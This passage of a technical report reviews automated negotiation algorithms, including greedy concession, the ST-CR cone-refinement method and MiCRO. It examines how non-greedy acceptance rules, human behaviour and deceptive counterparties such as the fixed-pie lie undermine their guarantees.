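Swapping the offers changes the expected utility by $p_1 p_2 (U_2 - U_1)$, so the agent should always start with the offer it prefers, however unlikely the counterparty is to accept it. The order matters only if the counterparty would accept both offers, and then the agent wants the better one. To decide which offers to include, the algorithm repeatedly adds the one that raises expected utility most, and stops when the gain is less than the utility lost by negotiating longer. Baarslag and colleagues prove that this gives the best plan for the agent's current beliefs, as long as each extra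 round loses at least as much utility as the one before.

In their example, an agent and a counterparty divide a pie, and the agent believes that if it asks for a share $x$, the counterparty will accept with probability $1 - x$. With time for one offer, the agent should ask for half, for an expected share of 0.25. With time for two, it should ask for 0.625 and, if that is refused, for half, which raises the expected share to 0.39.

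The algorithm did well in tests that compared it with winners of an annual competition for negotiating programs. In a scenario with 1,600 possible outcomes and a deadline of 15 rounds, it achieved an average utility of 0.95, and the best of its rivals achieved 0.89. But it was given the counterparty's true acceptance probabilities, and Baarslag and colleagues say its win was to be expected for this reason. The counterparty also fixed the set of offers it would accept before the negotiation, so it could not hold out for more. The paper leaves open how an agent should learn the probabilities in practice.

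Murthy and colleagues fill this gap by assuming greedy rationality. Their algorithm draws 100 random sets of weights, each a hypothesis about how much the responding agent values each good, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It calculates the chance that the agent will accept an offer by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which the offer would benefit the agent. If the agent refuses, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of those hypotheses by 0.1, then rescales all 100 probabilities to sum to 1.

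Suppose the responding agent is equally likely to value coffee at twice as much as milk or milk at twice as much as coffee (again an original example). The offering agent proposes to give coffee for an equal amount of milk, and the responding agent refuses. A greedy agent that preferred coffee would have accepted, so the probability that the responding agent prefers coffee falls from 50% to 9%. A second such refusal would lower it to 1%.

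This is gentler than cutting a cone, because a hypothesis's weight never reaches zero. It is equivalent to Bayesian updating for an agent who refuses a good offer a tenth as often as a bad one. But that makes sense only if the agent's mistakes are independent. An agent holding out for a better price will refuse many good offers for the same reason, and the algorithm treats each refusal as independent evidence. The published pseudocode makes this worse, because each update goes through all the refusals since the last accepted trade, including those it has already counted. If the algorithm updates after every refusal, three refusals that contradict a hypothesis reduce its weight by a factor of a million before rescaling, instead of the factor of a thousand it would get from counting each once.

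*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) also keeps a finite list of hypotheses about preferences, but judges them by the counterparty's offers rather than its refusals. The method assumes that the counterparty follows a concession strategy, in which its target utility changes during the negotiation. This assumption replaces greedy rationality, and the estimates will be wrong if the counterparty doesn't concede as expected.

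### Results in simulated trades

Murthy and colleagues tested the methods in simulations with 500 random scenarios for each setting. Both agents had quadratic utility functions and started with 100 units of every good, and no trade could move more than 5 units of any good. Some settings allowed fractional amounts, with three or five goods, and others allowed only whole units, with three goods. The greedy concession algorithm has to sort all possible offers, and with whole units there are about 1,300 for three goods and 161,000 for five.

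The simulations also varied how similar the agents' preferences were. Murthy and colleagues call agents "aligned" when their gradients point in similar directions. Aligned agents compete for the same goods, and few trades help both.

The other baselines used random search. The simplest proposed random trades that benefited the offering agent. One variant first repeated the last accepted trade, and another proposed random variations on it. Murthy and colleagues compare this approach to Klein and colleagues' procedure, in which a mediator makes random changes to a contract and hill-climbing agents vote on them.

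In the whole-unit scenarios, ST-CR needed fewer offers than the other methods to reach a similar combined gain for the two agents. Its advantage was larger when the agents wanted similar things, because random offers then rarely fell within the narrow range of trades that help both. But with enough offers, the simplest random search achieved a higher combined gain than ST-CR, probably because random search explores more of the possible trades.

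The greedy concession algorithm eventually produced the largest gains for the offering agent, which it is designed to maximise. ST-CR did about as well on this measure after a small number of offers, because the responding agent accepted more trades. It also gave the responding agent large gains within a few offers. When agents could trade any amount, increasing the number of goods from three to five slowed every method but widened ST-CR's lead.

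The comparison is a little unfair to the greedy concession algorithm. In this implementation, the agent starts with the offer that has the highest expected gain, taking into account the chance of acceptance. Baarslag and colleagues' version starts with the offer that has the highest utility, and they warn that starting with the highest expected gain may not be the best choice when the agent can make further offers. The result therefore doesn't show how much the original method would have earned.

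ST-CR is at a disadvantage when the agents want very different things. Most trades that help the offering agent then also help the responding agent, so proposing what the offering agent wants works well. ST-CR's right-angled offers are designed to gain information and may bring little benefit to either side.

Trade size also matters. In a separate test with five goods, Murthy and colleagues tried sizes from 0.01 to 100. When preferences were dissimilar, the largest trades brought the fastest gains at first. In the most dissimilar setting, however, they later fell behind trades of size 10, because large trades are too coarse once the agents are close to an efficient outcome. When preferences were similar, large trades had a much smaller advantage. This fits the theory, since larger trades allow larger errors in the estimated gradient.

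All the simulated responding agents followed the greedy rule, so the results support ST-CR as a fast search method when that rule holds. The paper's user study is a better test of what happens when people answer the offers.

### If the refusals mean something else

The guarantees for ST-CR could be badly wrong if the responding agent refuses offers that would benefit it. Every cut keeps the side of the cone that contains the offering agent's gradient. I infer from this that if the responding agent refuses everything, the cone closes in on that gradient, whatever the responding agent wants. The result would indicate that the two agents have the same preferences and that no worthwhile trade is left.

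In the example with two goods, ST-CR would infer that the responding agent values milk twice as much as coffee. The trade at 0.58 cups of milk per cup of coffee would still help both agents, but under the theorem their holdings would count as close to weakly Pareto optimal. The greedy concession algorithm would make a similar mistake, because repeated refusals lead it to give more weight to hypotheses under which the responding agent wants whatever the offering agent wants.

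ST-CR doesn't detect the problem from contradictory answers either. In the whole-unit version, wrong cuts sometimes leave no gradient consistent with all the refusals, so the algorithm widens the cone until some directions fit again. This is a reasonable response to errors caused by curvature or rounding, but a lying agent could produce the same contradictions, and the algorithm can't distinguish them from those errors.

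More generally, cutting a region in half after each answer is only as reliable as the model that determines where to cut. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) assumes that the lotteries an agent finds acceptable lie on one side of a flat boundary. It describes this as a modeling choice that makes the analysis possible, and does not claim that all people or institutions have such preferences. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that greedy rationality may not hold in some settings, and leave deceptive agents and agents with more complex acceptance strategies to future work.

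## Counterparties with more complicated acceptance rules

A responding agent may refuse a good offer because it follows a different acceptance rule from the one the offering agent assumes, rather than because it is lying or trying to influence later offers. Some agents require a minimum gain from each trade, some become less demanding as a deadline approaches, and some refuse offers they consider unfair. People and programs also make mistakes.

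### A minimum gain

Trading takes effort, so an agent may refuse trades that would benefit it only slightly. Suppose it accepts a trade only if its utility rises by at least $\tau$. The following derivation is original.

Let $d$ be the size of the trade, and let $s$ be the slope of the agent's utility in the direction of the trade, measured at its current holdings. If the utility function is $\beta$-smooth, as in the previous section, the trade raises utility by at least $sd - \beta d^2/2$. The agent refused, so the rise was less than $\tau$, and therefore

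$$s < \frac{\tau}{d} + \frac{\beta d}{2}.$$

For a greedy-rational agent $\tau$ is zero and only the second term remains. This is the limit behind the guarantees for ST-CR, the cone-refinement algorithm. The second term is the error from curvature, and smaller offers reduce it. But smaller offers increase the first term, because an agent that wants a minimum gain refuses a tiny trade however much it likes the direction. The limit is tightest when the two terms are equal, at

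$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\beta}},$$

where it comes to $\sqrt{2\beta\tau}$. No other trade size gives a tighter limit.

The coffee drinker from the first section holds 1.7 cups of coffee and 0.3 cups of milk, and its $\beta$ is about 9.24. Suppose it now requires a gain of at least 0.05 from every trade.

| Size of the refused trade | Threshold error | Curvature error | Upper limit on the slope |
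|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| 0.03 | 1.67 | 0.14 | 1.81 |
| 0.104 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.62 | 4.67 |

Suppose the offering agent proposes to swap 0.02 cups of coffee for 0.02 cups of milk, a trade of size 0.028. The drinker would gain 0.046, which is below its threshold, so it refuses. An offering agent that assumes greedy rationality concludes that the slope in this direction is at most 0.13, when it is actually 1.70. Including the threshold raises the limit to 1.90, which is correct but not very informative. The drinker would accept a swap of 0.1 cups, which is worth 0.18 to it.

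The drinker's utility rises by at most 1.98 per unit of distance in any direction, so the drinker refuses every trade smaller than about 0.025. This undermines both main guarantees for ST-CR. The certificate of efficiency after a run of refusals is informative only if the trades are tiny, and a threshold makes the agent refuse tiny trades. The theorem about agents that trade forever needs trades that shrink towards zero, and the agent would eventually refuse all of them.

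The threshold itself reduces efficiency only slightly. If the responding agent refuses every feasible trade of every size, then none is worth $\tau$ to it, and the outcome is within $\tau$ of weakly Pareto optimal. Efficiency suffers mainly when the offering agent tests only small trades and assumes that larger ones would be no better.

### Deadlines and the agent's own next proposal

Negotiating programs often bargain in pairs over a single contract. They take turns making offers, and if they haven't agreed by the deadline, neither gets anything. Accepting an offer ends the negotiation, so a program that takes the first profitable offer gives up any chance of a better one.

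In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) collected the acceptance rules that negotiating programs use and tested 102 versions of them. They took three of the strongest entrants from the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual tournament, and replaced their acceptance rules but kept their methods of making offers. Each program then negotiated with all seven entrants in four scenarios, including a contract for bicycle parts and a shared grocery order. The opponents couldn't accept offers, so the results depended only on the rule under test. Each rule went through 2,520 negotiations of up to three minutes. Utilities ranged from 0 to 1, with 0 for no deal.

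The most common rule compares the offer with the agent's own next proposal. If $x$ is the offer and $y$ is what the agent would propose next, it accepts when

$$a\,U(x) + b \geq U(y).$$

In the basic version $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the agent accepts if the offer is at least as good as its own planned proposal. Higher values make the agent more lenient.

| The agent accepts | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average utility |
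|---|---|---|
| Any offer worth at least 0.2 | 100% | 0.492 |
| Any offer worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.619 |
| Any offer worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.343 |
| Any offer at all once 95% of the time has passed | 100% | 0.648 |
| Any offer at least as good as its own next proposal | 81% | 0.683 |
| The same, with $a = 1.02$ and $b = 0.04$ | 89% | 0.737 |
| A combined rule | 100% | 0.762 |

The combined rule uses the basic comparison between the opponent's offer and the agent's own next proposal. In the last 2% of the time, it also accepts an offer that is better than everything the opponent proposed in a recent period equal in length to the time left. An agent that rejects such an offer can't expect a much better one.

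A greedy-rational agent would accept any offer worth more than zero, so it would do about as badly as the agent in the first row, which agreed immediately. The combined rule earned 55% more than that agent. Designers of competitive programs therefore have good reason not to make them greedy-rational, at least when only one deal is possible. Waiting also did not reduce the value of a deal in these tests.

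Under the basic rule, an agent refuses $x$ when it finds $x$ worse than $y$, the counter-offer it is about to make. An offering agent that knows the rule can therefore learn from the refusal and $y$ which contract its counterparty prefers. If it instead assumes greedy rationality, it wrongly concludes that the counterparty prefers no deal to $x$. Acceptances can mislead too. If an agent accepts every offer in the last 5% of the negotiating time, those acceptances reveal almost nothing about its preferences.

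Some rules depend on the agent's own earlier offers. One of the programs in the freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues estimates the value of continuing by averaging the values of the offer on the table and its own last offer, then multiplying by $\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the share of turns left. Suppose the offer on the table is worth 0.5 to the program and its own last offer was worth 0.9 (an original example that leaves out an adjustment for occupancy). Continuing is then worth $0.7\sqrt{r}$, and the program accepts once about half its turns have gone. If its last offer had been worth 0.7, it would accept after less than a third of them. Two agents with identical preferences can therefore respond differently to the same offer because one of them had asked for more in its last offer.

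The form of an offer can matter as well. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers programs that negotiate terms for cloud computing, describes an agent with three thresholds: one for rejecting offers, one for offers it can accept outright, and one, usually lower than the second, for provisional offers. If a provisional offer clears its threshold, the agent sends the same terms back as an offer that the other side can accept. The agent may therefore turn down terms that it would have proposed itself if they had arrived in a provisional offer.

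### MiCRO: conceding only in return for new offers

MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", is a simple strategy whose refusals depend on how many different offers the counterparty has made. Dave de Jonge introduced it in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022). The agent ranks every contract from best to worst for itself and proposes them in that order. It moves one place down the list only if the counterparty has made at least as many different offers as the agent has. Otherwise it repeats an earlier proposal. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to propose, if the offer meets its reservation value.

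In an original example, a MiCRO agent's five best contracts are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to it, and the counterparty keeps offering the one worth 0.7. MiCRO refuses twice, proposing first its best contract and then its second best. It then stops conceding, because the counterparty has made only one distinct offer, and refuses the contract worth 0.7 until the deadline. But if the counterparty makes two new offers instead of repeating the old one, even useless ones, MiCRO moves down two places and proposes the contract worth 0.7 itself.

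*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends the strategy to three or more agents. This version concedes only if every other agent has proposed or accepted at least as many different offers as it has. If it followed the average or the fastest conceder instead, one stubborn agent could concede nothing while the others conceded to each other. Under this rule, MiCRO may refuse one agent's offer because another agent is stubborn.

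In three-party tests against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, MiCRO had the highest average utility, 0.814. The runner-up had 0.805, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues say the gap may not be statistically significant. MiCRO reached a deal in 93% of its negotiations, a lower rate than two of its three rivals. When all three agents used MiCRO, none could do better by switching to one of the other programs. De Jonge presents MiCRO as a benchmark for other strategies, not as a tool for practical use, but its results show that a program can do well without modelling its counterparty and with an acceptance rule very different from the greedy one.

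### Refusing unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, but if not, both get nothing. The game has only one round, so refusing can't bring a better offer. A greedy-rational responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount.

People often refuse offers in ultimatum games. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected fewer offers when the share offered or the total sum was larger. They were also less willing to accept when they had to state in advance how they would answer each possible offer (the "strategy method"). A program that asks users for their limits beforehand may therefore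 get stricter limits than the users would apply to a real offer. *Social preferences across different populations*, which also reviews this literature, reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

An original calculation shows how such refusals affect an algorithm like ST-CR. Suppose the responding agent wants at least a share $q$ of the surplus from each trade, both agents measure utility in the same currency, and the responding agent can judge the other side's gain. Let $g_A$ be the offering agent's gradient and $g$ the responding agent's. For a small trade $T$, the offering agent gains about $g_A \cdot T$ and the responding agent about $-g \cdot T$. The responding agent accepts if its own gain is at least $\lambda = q/(1-q)$ times the other's, which is the same as

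$$-(g + \lambda g_A) \cdot T \geq 0.$$

The counterparty therefore behaves like a greedy-rational agent with the gradient $g + \lambda g_A$. The algorithm learns this combination, which makes the two agents' preferences look more alike than they are. Smaller trades don't reduce the bias, since both sides' gains shrink together.

The bias can be mild. In the previous section's example with two goods, both agents gain at any price between 0.5 and 0.667 cups of milk per cup of coffee. The upper end falls to 0.643 if the responding agent wants 20% of the surplus and to 0.6 if it wants half, so the agents can still trade in both cases.

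Real refusals don't follow a fixed share exactly, because the total sum also affects them. People who trade goods also can't see each other's gains, so they have to judge fairness by how an offer looks. This is a problem for ST-CR because its opening probes can ask for a good in return for nothing. The coffee drinker would benefit from giving away surplus milk, but a real person in the same position might find the request insulting.

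### Mistakes

The program Agent Smith finished last in the 2010 competition because its designers made an error in programming its acceptance rule. A counterparty negotiating with such a program cannot know that the program's refusals come from a bug.

Mistakes can also arise when a reply is misclassified before it reaches the algorithm. When people trade with ST-CR in ordinary language, a language model classifies each reply as an acceptance or a refusal. Murthy and colleagues instruct it to choose "refusal" if the reply is unclear. In one of their sample sessions, the program offered 10 bananas for 5 oranges, a trade the person had just proposed. The person asked whether they would be getting 10 bananas, and the program moved on to a different offer.

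Even rare mistakes add up when an algorithm relies on every answer. The previous section's 10° result for three goods depends on 57 refusals in a row. If each refusal has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance that none of them is a mistake is about 5%.

### How people answered the cone-refinement algorithm

Murthy and colleagues tested ST-CR on people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant traded three kinds of fruit with a computer. Both sides started with 50 of each fruit. The participant chose a target, such as 60 apples, 70 bananas and 30 oranges, and the computer had its own. The computer made offers, and the participant could accept, refuse or suggest something else. Sessions lasted up to ten minutes, with up to two minutes for each answer, and participants could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting closer to their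 targets.

The study compared three methods over 145 interactions. ST-CR handled 49, the greedy concession algorithm handled 43, and a program that first repeated the last accepted trade and then made random offers handled 53. ST-CR reached agreements fastest, taking 38 seconds per accepted trade, against 70 for greedy concession and 62 for random offers. It made 2.41 offers per accepted trade, against 3.49 for greedy concession and 2.65 for random offers. Participants accepted 10 trades on average with ST-CR, about 4 with greedy concession and about 6 with random offers.

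Murthy and colleagues also grouped the interactions by how similar the two sides' goals were, measured by the angle between the changes the participant wanted and those the computer wanted. A small angle means that both wanted to trade away the same fruits and get the same others in return. They assumed a quadratic utility function, so they estimated a trade's benefit to a participant as the reduction in squared distance to the target.

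| Angle between the goals | Measure | ST-CR | Greedy concession | Random offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60° | Interactions | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| | Share of accepted trades that hurt the participant | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| | Participant's total benefit | −774 | −1,515 | −868 |
| | Computer's total benefit | 320 | 615 | 377 |
| 60–120° | Interactions | 25 | 29 | 36 |
| | Share of accepted trades that hurt the participant | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
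| | Participant's total benefit | 64 | −108 | −210 |
| | Computer's total benefit | 504 | 651 | 537 |
| 120–180° | Interactions | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| | Share of accepted trades that hurt the participant | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| | Participant's total benefit | 850 | 729 | 1,025 |
| | Computer's total benefit | 518 | 588 | 609 |

A greedy-rational participant would have a harmful share of zero in every group. When goals were similar, most of the trades participants accepted moved them away from their chosen targets. They finished worse off than they started, although they would have lost nothing by refusing every trade. By this measure, they violated both the greedy rule and individual rationality over the whole session.

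ST-CR did less harm than the other methods when goals were similar. The groups are small, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.94 is about four standard errors, as calculated for this report, so it is unlikely to be chance. ST-CR's lead in combined benefit is less certain, because its combined benefit in the middle group was 568, against 543 for greedy concession, and results varied by more than 500 from one participant to the next. When goals were very different, ST-CR had the highest share of harmful trades. The greedy concession algorithm made more for the computer than ST-CR in every group, but participants lost heavily when goals were similar. A firm that looked only at its own gains and the number of accepted trades would not notice the harm.

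Murthy and colleagues give two possible explanations for the negative results: participants may not have been rational, or the quadratic function may not describe what they wanted. ST-CR doesn't use the quadratic function to model the participant, so if only the function is wrong, the algorithm may have found good trades that the researchers scored badly. But if people accept trades that hurt them, an acceptance no longer shows that a trade benefits both sides.

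The quadratic function differs from the study's bonus, which depended on the sum of the distances to the target for each fruit. In an example made up for this report, a participant has 50 of each fruit and wants 55 apples, 80 bananas and 50 oranges. Trading 4 bananas for 5 apples reduces the sum of the distances from 35 to 34, which slightly raises the bonus. But the squared distance rises from 925 to 1,156, so the trade is harmful under the quadratic function.

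This mismatch probably can't explain the largest losses. A participant who started 30 units from the target and lost 1,515 would finish about 49 units from it, which would almost always lower the bonus too. But the bonus could not fall below zero, so participants who were already further from the target than when they started had no financial reason to refuse another bad trade. Some may also have cared little about a target they had just made up, or accepted a loss in the hope of a better trade later.

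The high shares of accepted trades that were harmful also partly reflect which trades the computer offered. When both sides want the same fruit, most offers that help the computer hurt the participant, so even someone who answered at random would accept mostly harmful trades. Comparing how often participants accepted helpful and harmful offers would better test how closely their answers followed their goals.

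People also turn down offers that would help them. In the sample session with a target of 60 apples, 70 bananas and 30 oranges, the program offered 5 free apples. A greedy-rational agent would have accepted them, but the person asked for 10 bananas in exchange for 5 oranges. Later the program offered 5 free bananas, and the person repeated the request and got it. Under the quadratic function, the free apples were worth 75, the free bananas 175, and the exchange 475.

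### How far the remedies work

One remedy is to treat each refusal as weak evidence, as this study's version of the greedy concession algorithm does. When the counterparty refuses an offer that would be good for it under a hypothesis, the algorithm multiplies that hypothesis's weight by 0.1. This factor suits only a counterparty that refuses good offers a tenth as often as bad ones. In the ultimatum game, where every positive offer is good in terms of money, people refuse 16% of offers overall and more than half of those at or below 20% of the pot. The factor for lopsided offers should therefore be above 0.5. Five refusals would then cut a hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most 32, rather than the algorithm's 100,000.

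Softer updating also doesn't correct for people who accept harmful trades. The greedy concession algorithm used it in the user study and still had the highest share of harmful trades when goals were similar. The algorithm also picks offers for its own benefit, so this isn't a clean test of softer updating.

An agent can also estimate the counterparty's acceptance rule. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) lists two ways: assuming a simple rule, such as a fixed threshold, and training a neural network on the counterparty's behaviour. The network takes a lot of computing time because the agent has to update it after every proposal. Thresholds learned in one negotiation may be useless in another. In tests by Baarslag and colleagues, the best fixed threshold was about 0.6 for the bicycle contract and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the groceries, so a well-designed counterparty would adjust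 its threshold to the subject.

If a counterparty accepts only offers that give it a minimum gain, the offering agent may not need to know that threshold, $\tau$. When the agent makes larger and larger offers in one direction, the counterparty starts to accept at a size of roughly $\tau/s$, where $s$ is the slope in that direction, provided that curvature is small. Dividing the size for one direction by the size for another cancels out $\tau$ and gives the ratio of the slopes. In a calculation made for this report, the coffee drinker with a threshold of 0.05 starts giving up milk for nothing at a size of 0.028 and starts accepting the even swap at 0.031. The ratio is 1.12, close to the true ratio of 1.13. The method fails if the threshold falls over time, because the agent can't tell whether the counterparty accepted because the offer was larger or because it came later.

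Repeating a refused offer helps when the counterparty refuses by mistake and its mistakes are independent. If an agent wrongly refuses a good offer 10% of the time, it will do so three times in a row only once in a thousand. Repetition can also reveal an acceptance rule that relaxes as the deadline approaches. It is useless against a counterparty that requires a fixed minimum gain, and counterproductive against MiCRO, which concedes only in response to new offers. Enlarging the offer helps when the counterparty requires a minimum gain, but does little when it objects to how the gains are split, since both sides' gains grow together. The enlarged offer can also exceed what the counterparty wants.

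This checking uses up offers. Participants in the user study saw about 28 offers from ST-CR in a whole session, half the number of consecutive refusals it needs for the 10° result. Asking people what they would prefer may be more efficient. ST-CR already uses counter-offers to narrow its cone, and in the sample session the first counter-offer described the trade that the person eventually accepted.

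## Counterparties that lie about what they want

A deceptive agent also refuses offers that would benefit it, but it does so to mislead the other side. One way to model this is to suppose that the responding agent has a true utility function $f$ but answers every offer as a greedy-rational agent with a different utility function $g$ would. Its answers are consistent with each other because each is correct under $g$. The theorems from earlier sections still hold, but with $g$ in place of $f$. Trading with side payments ends at the outcome that maximizes the sum of the offering agent's utility and $g$. A long run of refusals shows that no trade would greatly benefit both the offering agent and an agent with utility function $g$. Neither result limits how much the real counterparty could still gain.

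### A lie about priorities

In an example made up for this report, agents A and B divide 10 units of X and 10 units of Y. A unit of X is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, and a unit of Y is worth 3 to A and 7 to B. A's program searches for an efficient division in whole units that gives both sides nearly equal value. It has A's true values but must rely on B's claims about B's values.

| B's claimed values for X and Y | A gets | B gets | Value to A | Claimed value to B | True value to B | True total |
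|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 (the truth) | 10 X | 10 Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 7 and 3 | 7 X | 3 X, 10 Y | 49 | 51 | 79 | 128 |
| 8 and 2 | 3 X, 10 Y | 7 X | 51 | 56 | 21 | 72 |

B gains 9 and A loses 21 when B claims to have A's priorities. A sees a division of 49 to 51 and has no reason to complain. B has to steer the outcome a little, because if both sides appeared to have the same priorities, every complete division would look efficient, including one that gives each side five units of each good and is worth only 50 to B. B can propose the division in the second row itself, or it can claim values of 6.9 and 3.1. A then appears to care slightly more about X, so the program gives A seven units of X and nothing else.

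In the last row, B exaggerates. The program now treats B as caring more about X than A does, so it gives B the good that B values least.

A short derivation, also original, shows which lies are safe for small trades. Let $g_A$ be A's preference gradient and $b$ be B's true one. Suppose B answers as if its gradient were

$$c = b + \lambda g_A, \qquad \lambda \geq 0.$$

A offers only trades with $g_A \cdot T \geq 0$, and B accepts only if $c \cdot T \leq 0$. For every trade that B accepts, therefore,

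$$b \cdot T = c \cdot T - \lambda\, g_A \cdot T \leq 0,$$

so B doesn't lose by its true preferences either. A liar who moves its stated priorities towards the other side's can answer consistently without ever having to accept a bad trade. Claims of 7 and 3 are the limit of such mixtures, and claims of 8 and 2 lie beyond it.

The previous section derived the same formula for an honest agent who insists on a share of the surplus. The offering agent therefore can't tell from answers to small trades whether its counterparty is lying or wants a fair split.

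### The fixed-pie lie

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) study the "fixed-pie lie" in negotiations with people. A negotiator tells this lie by falsely claiming to have the same priorities as the other side. Gratch and colleagues assume that people want an equal and efficient split, and that they reveal their priorities honestly if the other side seems to do the same. The lie confirms what psychologists call the fixed-pie bias, the tendency to assume that the two sides' interests are opposed, so that one can gain only at the other's expense.

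In the model, two sides divide several goods, and each side ranks the goods from most to least important. A good's rank determines its value, so with five goods the values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The liar looks for the false ranking that gets it the most value while the deal still looks fair and efficient to the other side. If there is the same amount of every good, the best lie is to copy the other side's ranking.

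Suppose two sides rank five divisible goods in opposite order (the numbers are calculated for this report). If both are honest, each gets 10.5 points. If one falsely claims to have the other's ranking, it gets 12.75 points and the other gets 7.5, half of the 15 points it would get from having all the goods. Gratch and colleagues compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five goods. When the goods were divisible, the lie always helped the liar unless the two sides' true rankings were identical. When each good had to go whole to one side, the lie sometimes didn't help the liar but never hurt it.

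These results assume that the liar knows the other side's ranking. If it doesn't, it has to ask questions such as "Do you like apples better than oranges?" and give some information in return. The fixed-pie liar agrees with every answer. Gratch and colleagues simulated this with five goods and opposite rankings, with 1 to 10 questions before a single final offer. Lying earned more than honesty after only a few questions, and the fixed-pie lie did best when the questions revealed the whole ranking, but honesty did better for some numbers of questions in between. A liar who agrees too early can get trapped, for example by claiming to love apples and then learning that the other side doesn't want them.

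Gratch and colleagues also tested whether people would fall for the lie. They recruited 75 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Participants read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and imagined being one of the negotiators. The final offer was the same in all three groups, but the opponent's statements about its preferences differed.

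| What the opponent revealed | Participants who accepted | Fairness of the offer (1–5) | Trust in the opponent (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same priorities as the participant's (a lie) | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Its true priorities | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The differences in acceptance and fairness between the liar and each of the other two opponents were statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not. A greedy-rational participant would have given the same answer in all three groups, because the offer was worth the same in each. The lie worked because the participants were also judging what the opponent would get.

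The honest opponent in this experiment revealed its priorities and then made the same lopsided offer as the liar. The result therefore shows that the lie makes an unfair offer easier to accept, not that a liar earns more than an honest negotiator who makes a fair offer. The participants also had no fruit or money at stake and couldn't ask their own questions. *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* (Nazari and Gratch, 2016) tests the model against a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and describes the original solution's assumptions as restrictive.

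### Lying to the cone-refinement algorithm

ST-CR, the cone-refinement algorithm of Murthy and colleagues, learns from answers to offers, so a liar has to mislead it by refusing offers. This original example uses the two traders from earlier, who both gain at any price between 0.5 and 0.667 cups of milk per cup of coffee. The responding agent, who buys the coffee, now answers every offer as if its limit were below 0.667.

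| Responding agent's pretended limit | First offer it accepts | Price | Its true gain | Offering agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 (the truth) | 5th | 0.577 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 0.55 | 9th | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 0.52 | 11th | 0.504 | 0.044 | 0.001 |

By lying, the responding agent nearly doubles its gain, but it has to refuse six more offers. ST-CR then repeats the accepted trade for as long as the responding agent keeps accepting, so the liar gets the better trade many times after a single delay. The algorithm works as intended throughout, since it finds a trade that benefits both the offering agent and the agent that the liar is imitating.

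If the responding agent refuses everything, the cone closes in on the offering agent's own gradient, as explained earlier, because every cut keeps the side that contains it. The result is a false certificate that no worthwhile trade is left. With three goods, ST-CR has completed 20 rounds of cuts after 43 refusals, and the cone's half-angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sin\theta = \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16,$$

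so $\theta$ is about 9.3°. ST-CR then concludes that the two gradients are less than 18.6° apart.

Suppose the offering agent values the three goods at 3, 2 and 1 per unit, and the responding agent really values them at 1, 2 and 3. Their gradients are 44° apart. If the offering agent gave one unit of the third good for one unit of the first, both would gain 2. But after 43 refusals, the formula for approximate efficiency implies that no trade of that size can raise both utilities by more than 1.69. Further refusals lower this limit, to 0.90 after 57, even though both agents could still gain 2.

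However, a liar who refuses every offer gains nothing. Refusing helps only if it brings better offers, as when a buyer refuses prices to lower them. Against ST-CR, the liar does better by pretending to want *almost* the same things as the offering agent, as in the table above.

A liar that refuses a series of offers also learns what to imitate. Each offer reveals a direction in which the offering agent is willing to trade, so a responding agent that knows the algorithm can calculate the same cone. After 43 offers, it knows the offering agent's gradient to within 9.3°.

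A lie does limited harm because the offering agent proposes only trades that appear to benefit it, whatever the other side wants. The lie can reduce its surplus but can't leave it worse off than when it started, except for a small loss if a trade overshoots. If the agent's utility function is $\beta$-smooth and it judges trades of size $d$ only by its gradient, it can lose at most $\beta d^2/2$ per trade. For a utility function like the coffee drinker's and trades of size 0.1, this bound is about 0.046. The agent can avoid even this loss by calculating what its utility would be after a trade before proposing it.

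### Followers who imitate another type

Game theorists have studied the same problem in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. A seller who posts a price is a leader, and so is a security service that decides how often to guard each building. If the leader doesn't know what the follower wants, it can try several strategies and learn from the responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that such methods rely on the follower not exploiting the leader's ignorance.

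*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if either target is successfully attacked, while the attacker gains 3 at the first target and 1 at the second. If the defender knows these values, it guards the first target three quarters of the time and the second one quarter of the time. The attacker's expected gain is 0.75 and the defender's expected loss is 0.25. If the attacker instead behaves during the learning phase as if both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard each half the time. The attacker then attacks the first target, which raises its expected gain to 1.5 and the defender's expected loss to 0.5.

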